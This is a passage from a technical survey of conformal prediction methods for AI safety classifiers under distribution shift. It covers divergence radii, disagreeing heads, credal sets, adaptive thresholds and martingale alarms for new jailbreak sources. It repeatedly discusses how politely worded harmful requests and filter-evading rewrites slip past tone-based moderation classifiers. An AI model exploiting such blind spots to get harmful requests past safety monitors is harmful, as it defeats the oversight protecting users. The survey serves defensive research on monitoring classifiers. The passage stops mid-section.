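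An f-divergence can measure the size of a shift. It takes the ratio of each score's frequency in the new distribution to its frequency in the old one, applies a function f to each ratio, and averages the results over the old distribution. Setting f(t) = (t−1)²/2 gives a version of the chi-squared divergence, which is zero if all frequencies stay the same and grows quickly if rare scores become common.

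The worst case within the radius turns out to be simple to calculate. For any f they consider, the highest threshold needed by any distribution within the radius is an ordinary quantile of the old scores, at a higher level than 1−α. For the chi-squared divergence and a radius ρ, the new level β solves

β − √(2ρβ(1−β)) = 1 − α.

At α = 0.1, a radius of 0.01 means calibrating at about 93.5%, and a radius of 0.05 at about 96.1%. The rest of the conformal procedure stays the same. If the actual shift is no larger than the radius, coverage is at least 90%, apart from a small finite-sample correction.

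The calculation is even simpler for total variation distance, though it lies outside the class of divergences that Cauchois and colleagues study. As in the bound from *C-GRPO*, a shift of size ρ lowers coverage by at most ρ. To keep 90% coverage after the shift, the operator has to calibrate at 90% + ρ:

| Total variation radius | Calibration level | Fewest examples for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
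| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.08 | 98% | 49 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.10 or more | 100% | no number is enough |

With a radius of 0.1, up to a tenth of new traffic can be of any kind, including prompts with a true label to which the classifier assigns almost no probability. Errors on those prompts could account for all the errors the guarantee permits. A method that allows for this can't make any errors on familiar prompts, so every prediction set must contain all labels.

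The choice of divergence matters as much as the radius. Suppose scores above the old 90% threshold become twice as common, rising from 10% to 20% of cases, while the distributions of scores above and below the threshold stay the same. The total variation distance is 0.1, and a method using that radius returns every label. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.056, and a method using that radius only raises the calibration level to 96.3%.

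The chi-squared method can produce smaller sets because it excludes some of the worst shifts. If a new distribution gives any probability to scores that never occur in the old one, its chi-squared divergence is infinite, so no finite radius includes it. Total variation allows such scores, up to the chosen share of the new distribution.

### Separating the changes and measuring how far scores move

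A single radius for all changes can be too cautious if an operator already knows how the mix of prompts has changed. Yang and Jin mention several methods, including one by Ai and Ren (2024) in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, that use a divergence ball only for the change in how labels depend on prompts. Density-ratio weights can then correct for the change in the prompts themselves.

For example, suppose slang prompts rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, and annotators' labels for the same prompts change by an average of 0.03 in total variation. The rise in slang alone is a change of 0.2, so if the total variation radius covers both changes, every set must contain all labels. With correct weights for slang, the radius only has to cover the 0.03, and calibrating the weighted scores at 93% is enough.

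If the calibration source contains no polite requests for help hurting someone, this separation doesn't help with them, because there is no old relation between such requests and their labels to compare with the new one.

Total variation can also exaggerate small changes. If a classifier returns only the scores 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and an update raises each by 0.01, the old and new scores have no values in common. The total variation distance between their distributions is then 1, the maximum, although adding 0.01 to the threshold would restore coverage.

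The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far the scores have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. In the example it is 0.01. If the distance is W, at most a share W/ε of the scores can move by more than ε, since otherwise the average would exceed W. Therefore, for any threshold q,

new coverage at q + ε ≥ old coverage at q − W/ε.

With W = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, coverage can fall by up to 5 percentage points, so an operator who wants 90% coverage can calibrate at 95% and add 0.2 to the threshold. If the 95th percentile of the old scores is 0.35, the threshold becomes 0.55, and requests for which the classifier assigns the two labels nearly equal probability get both labels.

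Hore and colleagues list two recent papers that use distances of this kind, *Wasserstein-regularized conformal prediction under general distribution shift* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Conformal prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov distribution shifts* (Aolaritei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The second paper's distance allows most scores to move slightly and a small share to move by any amount. If the slight movement is at most ε and the share is at most ρ, calibrating at 90% + ρ and adding ε to the threshold keeps coverage at 90%.

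### When the radius is right and the sets are still wrong

Even with a correctly chosen radius, coverage may fail on the requests where two definitions of harm disagree. Suppose polite requests for help with hurting someone make up 5% of new traffic and none of the calibration data, while the other 95% of traffic is unchanged. The total variation distance is then 0.05, and an operator who correctly guesses this value calibrates at 95%.

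With the tone-based classifier, the sets now cover 95% of the familiar requests, but every polite request for help with hurting someone can still get {safe}. Overall coverage under the injury rule is then 0.95 × 95%, or 90.25%. The guarantee holds because the extra coverage on familiar requests makes up for the lack of coverage on the new ones.

The higher threshold barely improves the detection of harm. In the earlier example, another 2% of traffic consisted of hostile requests for help with hurting someone, and the sets covered only 26% of all harmful requests. If the sets now cover 95% of those hostile requests instead of 90%, coverage of all harmful requests rises to 27%. The operator could avoid such low coverage only by using a much larger radius, which would put both labels in nearly every set, or by protecting the new requests separately.

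The Wasserstein distance has the same weakness. The true label's score for these requests is 0.03 under the hostility rule and 0.97 under the injury rule. Moving 5% of scores by 0.94 changes the average by only 0.047, so a large change in the scores of a few requests counts as a small shift.

Someone also has to choose the radius. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible future shifts from existing data, but describe it as "still heuristic". An operator could also compare scores from past months and choose a radius somewhat larger than any difference between them. This is reasonable if future changes resemble past ones, but past data can't rule out a new kind of request.

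New prompts without labels provide a partial check on the size of the shift. If a second classifier can tell old prompts from new ones with 60% accuracy, tested on equal numbers of each that it hasn't seen, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.2. Low accuracy doesn't prove the distance is small, because a better classifier might find a difference this one misses.

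Coverage depends on how much the scores of the true labels shift, not on how much the prompts do, and those scores depend on the definition of harm. If the hostility rule is right, the new polite requests have the same low scores as other polite requests, and the scores shift very little. If the injury rule is right, nearly 5% of all scores rise to 0.97. The operator can't tell which shift has occurred from the old labels and the new prompts, and would need labels for some of the new requests.

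## Prediction sets that widen where models disagree

An operator can learn which definition of harm is right by having a few new requests labeled, but only if the definitions differ on those requests. A single classifier can't identify these requests because it follows only one rule. An operator could instead train several classifiers that fit the old labels equally well and compare their predictions on new requests. Where they disagree, the operator can ask a person for a label or return a larger prediction set.

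### Training heads to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method called DivDis that searches for such rival rules. It uses one neural network with several heads, which are output layers that share the rest of the network but make separate predictions. The training data are labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. Training minimises

error on the labelled examples + λ × mutual information between the heads on the unlabelled examples,

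where λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part makes every head fit the old labels. The second part penalises heads whose predictions reveal each other. For two heads, the mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) ln( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ),

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled examples that get label a from one head and label b from the other. It is zero if the two heads' predictions are statistically independent.

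Suppose the unlabelled data contain politely and hostilely worded requests, each with a dangerous or harmless aim, and all four combinations are equally common. If one head follows the injury rule and the other the hostility rule, each combination of labels occurs in a quarter of cases, and the mutual information is zero. If both heads follow the same rule, or one always gives the opposite label from the other, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. Lee and colleagues chose this measure over plain disagreement because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same feature.

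Once the heads differ, people label the new examples on which the heads disagree most, and the operator keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels to choose between two heads.

### Why an ordinary ensemble is not enough

The usual way to get several models is to train an ensemble, starting each model from different random values. Lee and colleagues compared this with DivDis on an artificial task with three input features, measuring how strongly each model's predictions correlated with each feature. The separately trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three features, while the DivDis heads spread out towards rules based on single features. Random starting values therefore did not produce models that covered the range of rules consistent with the data.

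The same thing happened with photographs of birds, where every waterbird in the training data appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so a model could learn to classify by either the bird or the background. On the worst combination of bird and background, an ensemble of two models reached 34.8% accuracy, and choosing the better of the two with extra labels raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%.

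Another test resembled Armstrong's task with two digits. Each training image joined a handwritten zero to a photograph of a car, or a one to a photograph of a truck. On new images that mixed these pairings, methods that learn a single rule identified the vehicle no better than chance, while DivDis was right over 75% of the time and needed only one label to pick the right head.

DivDis can still miss a rule that is hard to learn. In one test, each image contained four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the training labels. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each picture when only that picture determines the correct label. Guessing would give 50%.

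| Picture that determines the label | Upper bound | Two heads | Four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| House number | 89.7% | 66.5% | 75.1% |
| Item of clothing | 77.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Photograph of an object or animal | 68.7% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

None of the four heads learned much about the photographs. Hostile wording is easier to detect than danger, so an operator could train several heads that all learn versions of the hostility rule.

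The unlabelled data affect the result too. Suppose 2% of requests in the log are hostile and ask for help hurting someone, 5% ask for the same thing politely, and the rest are polite and harmless. If one head follows the hostility rule and the other follows the injury rule, their mutual information is about 0.056. If the second head instead flags all the hostile requests and enough of the rest to make up half the log, the mutual information is only 0.014. The penalty is therefore lower for a head that raises false alarms than for the head the operator wants. Lee and colleagues add an optional term that keeps each head's share of each label near a chosen value, which would help if the operator knows roughly how common harmful requests are. If the log contains no polite requests for dangerous help, nothing in the training encourages the heads to disagree about them.

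Pagliardini and colleagues pursued the same idea, also in 2022, by training models one after another so that each disagreed with the earlier ones on new data. Teney and colleagues did so by making models rely on different parts of the input. On images of tissue from a hospital that supplied no training labels, one version of their method identified tumours with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for DivDis.

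The disagreement these methods look for is related to predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different labels to the same input. Accuracy limits how often models can disagree on familiar prompts, so two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of prompts can disagree on at most 10% of them. This limit doesn't apply to new kinds of request, and two classifiers that were perfect on the old data can disagree on every new prompt.

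### Three heads and one polite request

An operator could keep all the heads and return every label that at least one of them predicts. Suppose three heads give a polite request for help hurting someone harm scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Two heads label it harmful and one labels it safe, so the prediction set is {safe, harmful}. Averaging the scores would give 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.45 the set would be {harmful}. The two-to-one vote is weak evidence for that label because the heads are a few rules that training happened to find and do not provide independent evidence. Adding more heads could reverse the majority.

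The union contains the correct label only if at least one head extrapolates correctly. With two labels, this is guaranteed whenever the heads disagree, because one of them must be right. But the heads may also agree on the wrong label. Suppose someone politely asks for help emptying another person's bank account, and the operator's definition of harm includes financial loss. Heads that have learned to detect only injury and hostility all label the request safe, so the union is {safe} and omits the correct label.

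When there are more than two labels, the union of the heads' predictions can miss the correct label even if the heads disagree. For example, if three heads predict remove, remove and allow, the union misses the correct action when the policy calls for restrict. The choice of heads therefore limits coverage, just as the choice of sources does when an operator combines sets from several moderation teams. Unlike the heads, which supply only predictions, those teams supply labels for calibration.

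### Covering a whole set of distributions

A union of labels doesn't reflect how confident each head is. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead treat the probabilities from an ensemble as the corners of a credal set, which contains every mixture of them. For the three heads above, the credal set contains harm probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

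Their method chooses the probability with which each label enters the prediction set. If b_h and b_s are these probabilities for "harmful" and "safe", the method minimises the average set size, b_h + b_s, while requiring

p × b_h + (1 − p) × b_s ≥ 1 − α

for the harm probability p from every head. The left side is the coverage for this request if p is the true probability. A mixture of heads has a coverage between theirs, so checking the heads is enough. At α = 0.1 the results are:

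| Harm probabilities in the credal set | Chance of including "harmful" | Chance of including "safe" | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 95% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 100% | 75% | 1.75 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 1.8 |

Any credal set that contains a probability of 0.5 gives the last result, an average of 1.8 labels, which is also the minimum for the injury and hostility rules. An operator could get such sets without reading the request, by including each label 90% of the time.

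If the credal set contains the true label distribution at an input, this method covers the label with probability at least 1−α at that input. This assumption lets Javanmardi and colleagues avoid Vovk's theorem about coverage at every input, but using an ensemble does not guarantee that it holds. For example, three heads that all learned the hostility rule could give harm probabilities from 0.01 to 0.03 for a request that is certainly harmful.

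### Calibration with known label distributions

A weaker assumption is that the credal set contains the true distribution for most inputs. If it does for 90% of inputs, coverage is at least 1−α on those inputs. Conformal prediction can produce such credal sets, much as it produces the regions for annotators' opinions. This requires calibration examples with known label distributions, which researchers approximate by asking many people to label each example.

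The resulting credal sets may be too large to help. Javanmardi and colleagues tried this on about 310 medical scans, each rated by radiologists as one of two quality classes. The prediction sets held 1.80 labels on average and covered 90% of the labels, which matches the procedure that includes each label 90% of the time. Nearly all the credal sets must therefore have been so wide that the scan did not affect the prediction set. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, the prediction sets averaged 6.55 labels when the target for the credal sets was 90%, and 1.72 when it was 80%.

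If nobody knows how often the credal sets contain the true label distribution, calibration can adjust the coverage that the method requires from each head. Javanmardi and colleagues raise this requirement until enough calibration examples have at least 90% coverage under their known label distributions. This guarantees that a new input also has at least 90% coverage with a chosen probability, here 90%. The table shows the results for credal sets from an ensemble.

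| | Photographs, 10 labels | Sentence pairs, 3 labels | Medical scans, 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with at least 90% coverage, before calibration | 52% | 61% | 33% |
| Same, after calibration | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Average set size, before calibration | 1.09 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Average set size, after calibration | 1.45 | 2.40 | 1.93 |

Before calibration, the sets covered 90% of all labels across the photographs, but only about half of the individual photographs had 90% coverage. On the scans, the method reached its target by returning both labels almost every time. Only about 31 scans were available for calibration and another 31 for testing, so the scan figures are rough.

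The credal sets contributed little to these results. When the researchers averaged the ensemble's outputs into one distribution and calibrated a standard method in the same way, just as many inputs reached 90% coverage, and the prediction sets were the same size or slightly smaller. Most of the improvement came from knowing the label distributions. When the researchers calibrated with single labels instead, only 77% of the scans reached 90% coverage.

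A test on corrupted photographs shows how far the sets widen when the inputs change. The researchers kept the calibration from clean images and added random noise to the new ones:

| New photographs | Average set size | Share of labels covered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.45 | 98% |
| Slight noise | 2.59 | 96% |
| Moderate noise | 3.52 | 77% |
| Heavy noise | 3.57 | 67% |

The sets more than doubled in size, but this made up for the lost accuracy only when the noise was slight. Between moderate and heavy noise, coverage fell by ten percentage points while the sets barely grew. The averaged ensemble did slightly worse under heavy noise, covering 64% of labels with 3.30 labels per set. The ensemble members apparently made many of the same mistakes.

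For numerical predictions, such as a harm rating, *CREDO* (2026) offers a counterpart that combines credal sets with conformal calibration.

### Thresholds that rise where data are scarce

Calibrating on known label distributions is expensive, because many people have to judge each example. EPICSCORE, a method that Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, introduced, needs only ordinary labels and works with any nonconformity score s. It gives each input its own threshold:

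1. Split the calibration set into two parts.
2. On one part, compute the nonconformity scores and fit a Bayesian model that predicts the distribution of scores for a given input. A Bayesian model averages over many possible explanations of the data, weighted by their plausibility, so its predictions usually spread out where it has few examples.
3. Let F(s | x) be the predicted probability that the score at input x is at most s. Replace each original score s(x, y) by s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x).
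4. Compute an ordinary conformal threshold t from the new scores on the other part of the calibration set.
5. For a new input, keep every label whose new score is at most t.

The last step keeps a label if its original score is at most the t-quantile of the predicted distribution at that input. Suppose t is 0.9. For a familiar kind of prompt, the model might predict scores around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a threshold of 0.33 if the distribution is roughly normal. For an unfamiliar kind, it might predict the same average with a standard deviation of 0.3, which raises the threshold to 0.58. A prompt with a harm score of 0.55 gets an empty set at the lower threshold and both labels at the higher one.

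If the examples are exchangeable, marginal coverage holds for any Bayesian model, because the operator fits the model without using the second part of the calibration set. A bad model affects only the size of the prediction sets and how coverage varies between inputs.

Cabezas and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 1−α at each input as the calibration set grows, provided the Bayesian model's predictions converge to the true distribution of scores at every input. The operator has no reason to assume this convergence where the calibration source contains no examples.

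Unfamiliar inputs got larger sets in experiments, although no theorem guarantees this. Cabezas and colleagues used 60,000 small photographs of 100 kinds of object, a classifier with 47% accuracy, and a coverage target of 80%. They compared the 150 test images in the sparsest regions with the 150 in the densest. A standard method gave the sparse images larger sets than the dense ones, but never returned more than 20 labels. EPICSCORE gave the sparse images larger and more varied sets than the standard method.

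Cabezas and colleagues also grouped the prediction sets by size and measured coverage in each group. The lowest coverage in any group was 73.4% with EPICSCORE, much closer to the target than the standard method's 55.3%. This indicates that EPICSCORE often added labels to the sets that needed them. However, all these images came from one shuffled collection, so even the unusual ones were exchangeable with the calibration images. They leave changes in the distribution to future work.

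Cabezas and colleagues describe a simple version of EPICSCORE for classification, in which a label's score is the total probability of all labels that fit at least as well. When a safety classifier has only the labels "safe" and "harmful", the one it considers less likely always gets a score of 1. If that label is correct in clearly fewer than 10% of calibration cases, a 90% target gives a threshold below 1, and no set contains both labels. If it is correct more often, the threshold is 1 and every set contains both. An operator who wants larger sets only for unfamiliar prompts would have to use the general version, which they also used for the 100 kinds of object.

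The general version can still fail when the classifier is confidently wrong. For polite requests for help hurting someone, the tone-based classifier gives "harmful" a nonconformity score of 0.97, so the set remains {safe} even when the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.58. The threshold may not rise at all if the Bayesian model's inputs are mostly features of tone, because the model then treats these requests as ordinary polite ones.

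### What the size of a conformal set measures

Cabezas and colleagues designed EPICSCORE because they think standard conformal scores mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the labels. Split conformal prediction fits this description in one respect, since the same reported probability gives the same set whatever the source of the uncertainty. A classifier may report a 60% probability of harm because annotators disagree about the prompt or because it has not learned the right rule.

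*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh et al., 2026) shows that this description doesn't hold for full conformal prediction, the original version, which retrains the model for every candidate label. To test the label "harmful", the method adds the new prompt to the data as a harmful example, retrains the model, and checks how well the label fits. It then does the same for "safe".

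Retraining changes the size of the sets in two ways. The model learns from the calibration examples as well as the training examples, which tends to make it more accurate and the sets smaller. It also learns from the label under test, which makes that label fit better whether or not it is correct. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the second effect formability. For a label c and input x it is

Φ is the probability of c after training on the calibration data and the pair (x, c), minus its probability after training on the calibration data alone.

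For a Bayesian model, formability has an exact relation to epistemic uncertainty. Let w be the average probability that the plausible versions of the model give to label c before the new example. Seeing the label makes each version more plausible in proportion to the probability p that it gave to c. The new average is therefore the average of p² divided by w. Subtracting w gives

Φ = variance of p / w.

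The variance measures how much the plausible versions disagree, and it is zero if they all give the same probability.

Suppose the three heads from the earlier example are equally plausible versions of one model, and their harm probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10% average 60%. Adding the request to the training data as a harmful example raises the average probability of "harmful" from 60% to 81%, and adding it as a safe example instead raises that of "safe" from 40% to 72%. If a label needs a probability of at least 55% to be included, and retraining doesn't change this threshold, full conformal prediction returns both labels. Split conformal prediction uses the original averages, so it returns only {harmful}. If all three heads had given 60%, retraining would not have changed the probabilities, and both methods would return {harmful}.

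Full conformal sets can therefore grow because of epistemic uncertainty. In tests on photographs and on a network of research papers, full conformal prediction produced larger sets than split conformal prediction when labelled data were scarce. The difference shrank and eventually reversed with more calibration data, which fits the theory because a single example can change the model less when there are more data.

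The difference in set size is still a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it mixes the two effects of retraining and reduces a continuous change in probability to whether a label is in or out of the set. Zargarbashi and colleagues got better results by using formability directly to estimate the variance. In many tests, this detected classification errors about as well as the best existing measures. An older measure that also retrains on each label was better at recognising new kinds of input.

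In a simple case, full conformal prediction recovers the two rival definitions of harm without being given them. Suppose a linear model scores harm as a × injury + b × hostility, and every choice with a + b = 1 fits the labelled data perfectly. If a polite request for help hurting someone is added to the data, retraining produces the injury rule when the request is labelled harmful and the hostility rule when it is labelled safe. The retrained model fits all the data exactly in both cases, so both labels stay in the prediction set. Split conformal prediction would use whatever values of a and b the original training happened to produce.

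This works because the model can represent both rules and a single example can switch it from one to the other. If its features describe only tone, thousands of harmless polite requests prevent the switch, and the model still fits the label "harmful" poorly. It would also miss financial harm, because it has no feature for it.

Zargarbashi and colleagues avoided retraining language models by making a single small update to part of the model. They tested this only on multiple-choice questions with four options, and they regard a clear definition of formability for language models as an open problem.

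## Updating thresholds and raising alarms during deployment

An operator who learns the correct labels of past requests can use them to adjust the threshold while the classifier is in use. Unlike the fixed radius of Cauchois and colleagues, this method doesn't require the operator to guess the size of a future shift.

### A threshold that moves after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α with a working level α_t that changes after each case:

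α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set for case t missed the true label and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size that the operator chooses. The method takes the threshold for case t from the calibration scores at level 1 − α_t. A miss lowers α_t, which raises the next threshold and tends to enlarge the next set. A hit has the opposite effect but is weaker. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. Five cases might go like this:

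| Case | Working level α_t | Calibration level | Result | Next α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90.0% | hit | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 89.9% | hit | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 89.8% | miss | 0.093 |
| 4 | 0.093 | 90.7% | hit | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.094 | 90.6% | miss | 0.085 |

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data, which may drift, jump or even come from an adversary. If α_t falls below 0, the method returns every label, so the next case is a hit and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the method returns an empty set, so the next case is a miss and α_t falls. The working level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since α_t changes by γ(α − err_t) each time, its total change over T cases is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Dividing by γT gives

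|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting level. With γ = 0.01, a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 labelled cases, the right side is 0.91/100, so the average error is within about 0.9 percentage points of the target.

With a larger γ, the method reacts faster to a shift, but the sets swing between too small and too large. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, which doubles the bound to about 1.8 points. They tested the method on daily stock market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the roughly 3,000 counties by time zone because eastern counties report first. With a fixed error level, coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, but the adaptive method kept it near 90% throughout.

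### Misses on one kind of request, repaid on others

The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over time, not to any single case. Gibbs and Candès also prove that coverage at individual steps is close to the target on average, but only under a specific model of the data in which the shift is small.

Average coverage can hold even when the method misses a run of requests involving a new kind of harm, because sets that are too wide for familiar requests later make up for the misses. Suppose a tone-based classifier receives a run of polite requests for help hurting someone, and the operator immediately labels each one by the injury rule. The label "harmful" has a nonconformity score of 0.97, higher than any calibration score. The method then misses 12 such requests in a row before α_t falls from 0.1 to −0.008 and the sets start to include both labels. If the run ends there, the next eight familiar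 requests get both labels unnecessarily, and it takes 108 hits in a row to bring α_t back to 0.1.

A steady trickle of these requests is worse, because if they make up 5% of traffic, the method can miss every one and still reach its 10% target. The working level α_t then settles where the sets miss about 5.3% of familiar requests and all of the new ones, since 0.95 × 5.3% + 5% is 10%. If the new requests make up 20% of traffic, missing them all would exceed the target, so α_t repeatedly drops below zero. About half of all sets, including those for harmless requests, then contain both labels, and the method still misses about half of the new harmful requests.

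An operator could run a separate working level for harmful cases and update it only when a harmful label arrives. The same proof applies, but T counts only harmful cases. If 2% of 10,000 requests are harmful, T is 200 and the bound is 0.91/2, or about 46 percentage points, which guarantees very little.

The update also requires a label for every case. Stock prices and election results become public soon after the forecast, but Leong notes that labels for a deployed safety classifier usually don't arrive in real time.

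### Asking for one label in twenty

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who never learns whether a prediction set contained the correct label. For each prompt, the method either returns a set or sends the prompt to someone who can label it (a query), but not both. It chooses which prompts to query at random and uses their labels in place of feedback on the sets. For a stream of T prompts, the paper recommends a query rate of 1/∛T, or about 5% for 8,000 prompts.

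The method picks prompts for labelling at random, so the labelled prompts represent the whole stream. At a query rate of 5%, each one stands for about 20 prompts. Each label also shows what the outcome for that prompt would have been at every possible threshold, so one query updates the estimates for all thresholds.

The method chooses from a fixed list of thresholds, M. With threshold m, the set contains every label whose probability is within m of the highest one. At m = 0 that is only the classifier's preferred label, and at m = 1 it is every label. The method estimates the total reward each threshold would have earned so far, and picks thresholds with higher estimates more often. A threshold earns

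1 − m(1 − β)

if its set contains the correct label, and nothing otherwise. The parameter β is therefore the reward for returning every label, and a higher β makes large sets more attractive.

For example, suppose the correct label is in the set for 70% of prompts at m = 0, for 80% at m = 0.2, and always at m = 1. The table gives the average rewards:

| β | m = 0 | m = 0.2 | m = 1 | Best threshold |
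|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1 |

Small changes in β can therefore move the method from one extreme to the other. Skalse and colleagues also saw this on real data, and offer a version that adjusts β during use to bring coverage closer to a chosen target.

β is also nearly a lower limit on coverage. Whatever the stream, expected coverage is at least

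β − (2√(ln |M|) + 1) / ∛T,

where |M| is the number of thresholds. This coverage counts every query as a miss, since the method returns no set for that prompt.

The researchers tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as safe or by type of risk. The classifier was a DistilBERT model with 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk. They trained it only on ordinary prompts and then ran the method on 6,404 prompts rewritten to get past a filter. On a separate test set, the classifier's accuracy was 78.5% for ordinary prompts and 59.1% for rewritten ones.

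With β at 0.75, increasing the number of thresholds from 8 to 64 cut the average set size, which the paper calls inefficiency, from 5.75 labels to 2.99 and lowered coverage from 0.776 to 0.721. Going beyond 64 changed little. A finer list includes thresholds between the coarse steps, so the method can select a tighter one, which lowers coverage somewhat. Among the roughly 95% of prompts that the method did not query, the sets contained the correct label about 82% of the time with 8 thresholds and 76% with 64.

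The formula guarantees much less than that, only 54% coverage with 8 thresholds and 48% with 64. The deduction shrinks slowly as the stream grows. With 8 thresholds, it would take about 470,000 prompts to reduce it to 5 percentage points.

Skalse and colleagues also compared their method with adaptive conformal inference, which used every label. It produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the gap was modest given that it used about 20 times as many labels. In both cases the rewritten prompts came as one shuffled stream, so they differed from the training data but did not shift further during the stream. In a separate test on images, Skalse and colleagues' method recovered quickly from an abrupt change mid-stream. The guarantee requires a stream fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who change their prompts in response to what the system blocks.

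Random queries can also miss rare types of prompts. In a stream of 10,000 prompts, the method queries about 4.6%. If 500 of them are polite requests for help hurting someone, it will label about 23. If only 20 are, it has a 39% chance of labeling none. Even 23 labels may not change the sets, because the method uses the same thresholds for all prompts and rewards small sets that work for most of them.

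### Betting against exchangeability

An operator can leave the sets as they are and ask for labels only when new prompts no longer seem to resemble the old ones. Conformal p-values, which the phishing filter of Bista and colleagues also uses, can test for this. A small p-value means that few of the examples so far fit as badly as the new one. Under exchangeability, with ties broken at random, every value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so a long run of small p-values suggests that the prompts have changed.

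A conformal test martingale turns this suspicion into a bet. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which uses such bets to decide when a model needs retraining, describes them as gambling against the uniform distribution of the p-values. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each example by a factor that averages 1 if the p-values are uniform. A simple choice is

1 + λ(1 − 2p),

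where λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55.

If the examples are exchangeable, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of the capital ever reaching 20 to at most 1/20, however long the gambler plays. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. If new prompts produce p-values around 0.05, the capital passes 20 after nine of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend tests of this kind for monitoring deployed models, where the change may be sudden and its timing is unknown.

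*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) traces the first use of conformal martingales for detecting changes to work by Ho in 2005. Older change-detection statistics require strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, while conformal martingales require only exchangeability before it. They must be computed from the p-values alone because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, a martingale that uses the full data stays constant under exchangeability and so could never raise an alarm.

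The ordinary version becomes less able to detect a shift the longer the shift goes unnoticed, because each new prompt joins the pool against which the method ranks later ones. Suppose the pool has 500 old prompts, and every new prompt scores higher than all of them. The first new prompt gets a p-value of about 0.002. After 500 new prompts, the p-values range from 0 to 0.5, and after 4,500, from 0 to 0.9, which is close to the 0 to 1 range that exchangeable data would produce. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a remedy that compares every new score with a fixed reference set. A small reference set may be unrepresentative by chance, so the remedy includes a penalty for this error.

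Leong tested alarms on the same four moderation models whose coverage fell on shifted prompts. The main test compared the scores of the latest 100 or 200 prompts with those of a fixed reference set and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, with an average delay of about 40 prompts when it used the latest 100. On 200 streams per classifier that had no shift, it raised false alarms in 2.0% to 9.5% of streams, compared with 0.0% to 1.0% for a martingale. The main test raised false alarms 5.4 times as often on more varied traffic, unless Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic.

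The shifted prompts were again mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so these detection rates are weak evidence of whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

### When no known source explains the prompts

A single reference set can also cause alarms about changes the operator already knows how to handle. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) designed a detector that ignores switches between known jailbreak sources and reacts only to new ones. They define a source as one attack method used on one chatbot.

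1. Compare the chatbot's internal representation of the prompt with those of each known source. Using that source's calibration prompts, turn the distance into a p-value.
2. For each source, average −ln p over the last ten prompts. The average is about 1 if the prompts come from that source, and higher if they fit it badly.
3. Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the source that best explains the recent prompts.
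4. Raise an alarm if this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Their main test uses a threshold of 2.556. Averages of 1.0 for one source and 3.6 for another don't raise an alarm, because the first source explains the prompts. Averages of 3.1 and 3.6 both exceed the threshold, so they raise an alarm if they persist. Yang and Jin's max-p aggregation follows the same logic.

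The researchers compared this windowed method with a cumulative one that uses all prompts since the start. At each prompt, the cumulative method takes the largest p-value among the sources, raised slightly to allow for sampling error, and updates a running total:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p)).

The added 1 places a fresh bet at every prompt, since nobody knows when a new source will appear.

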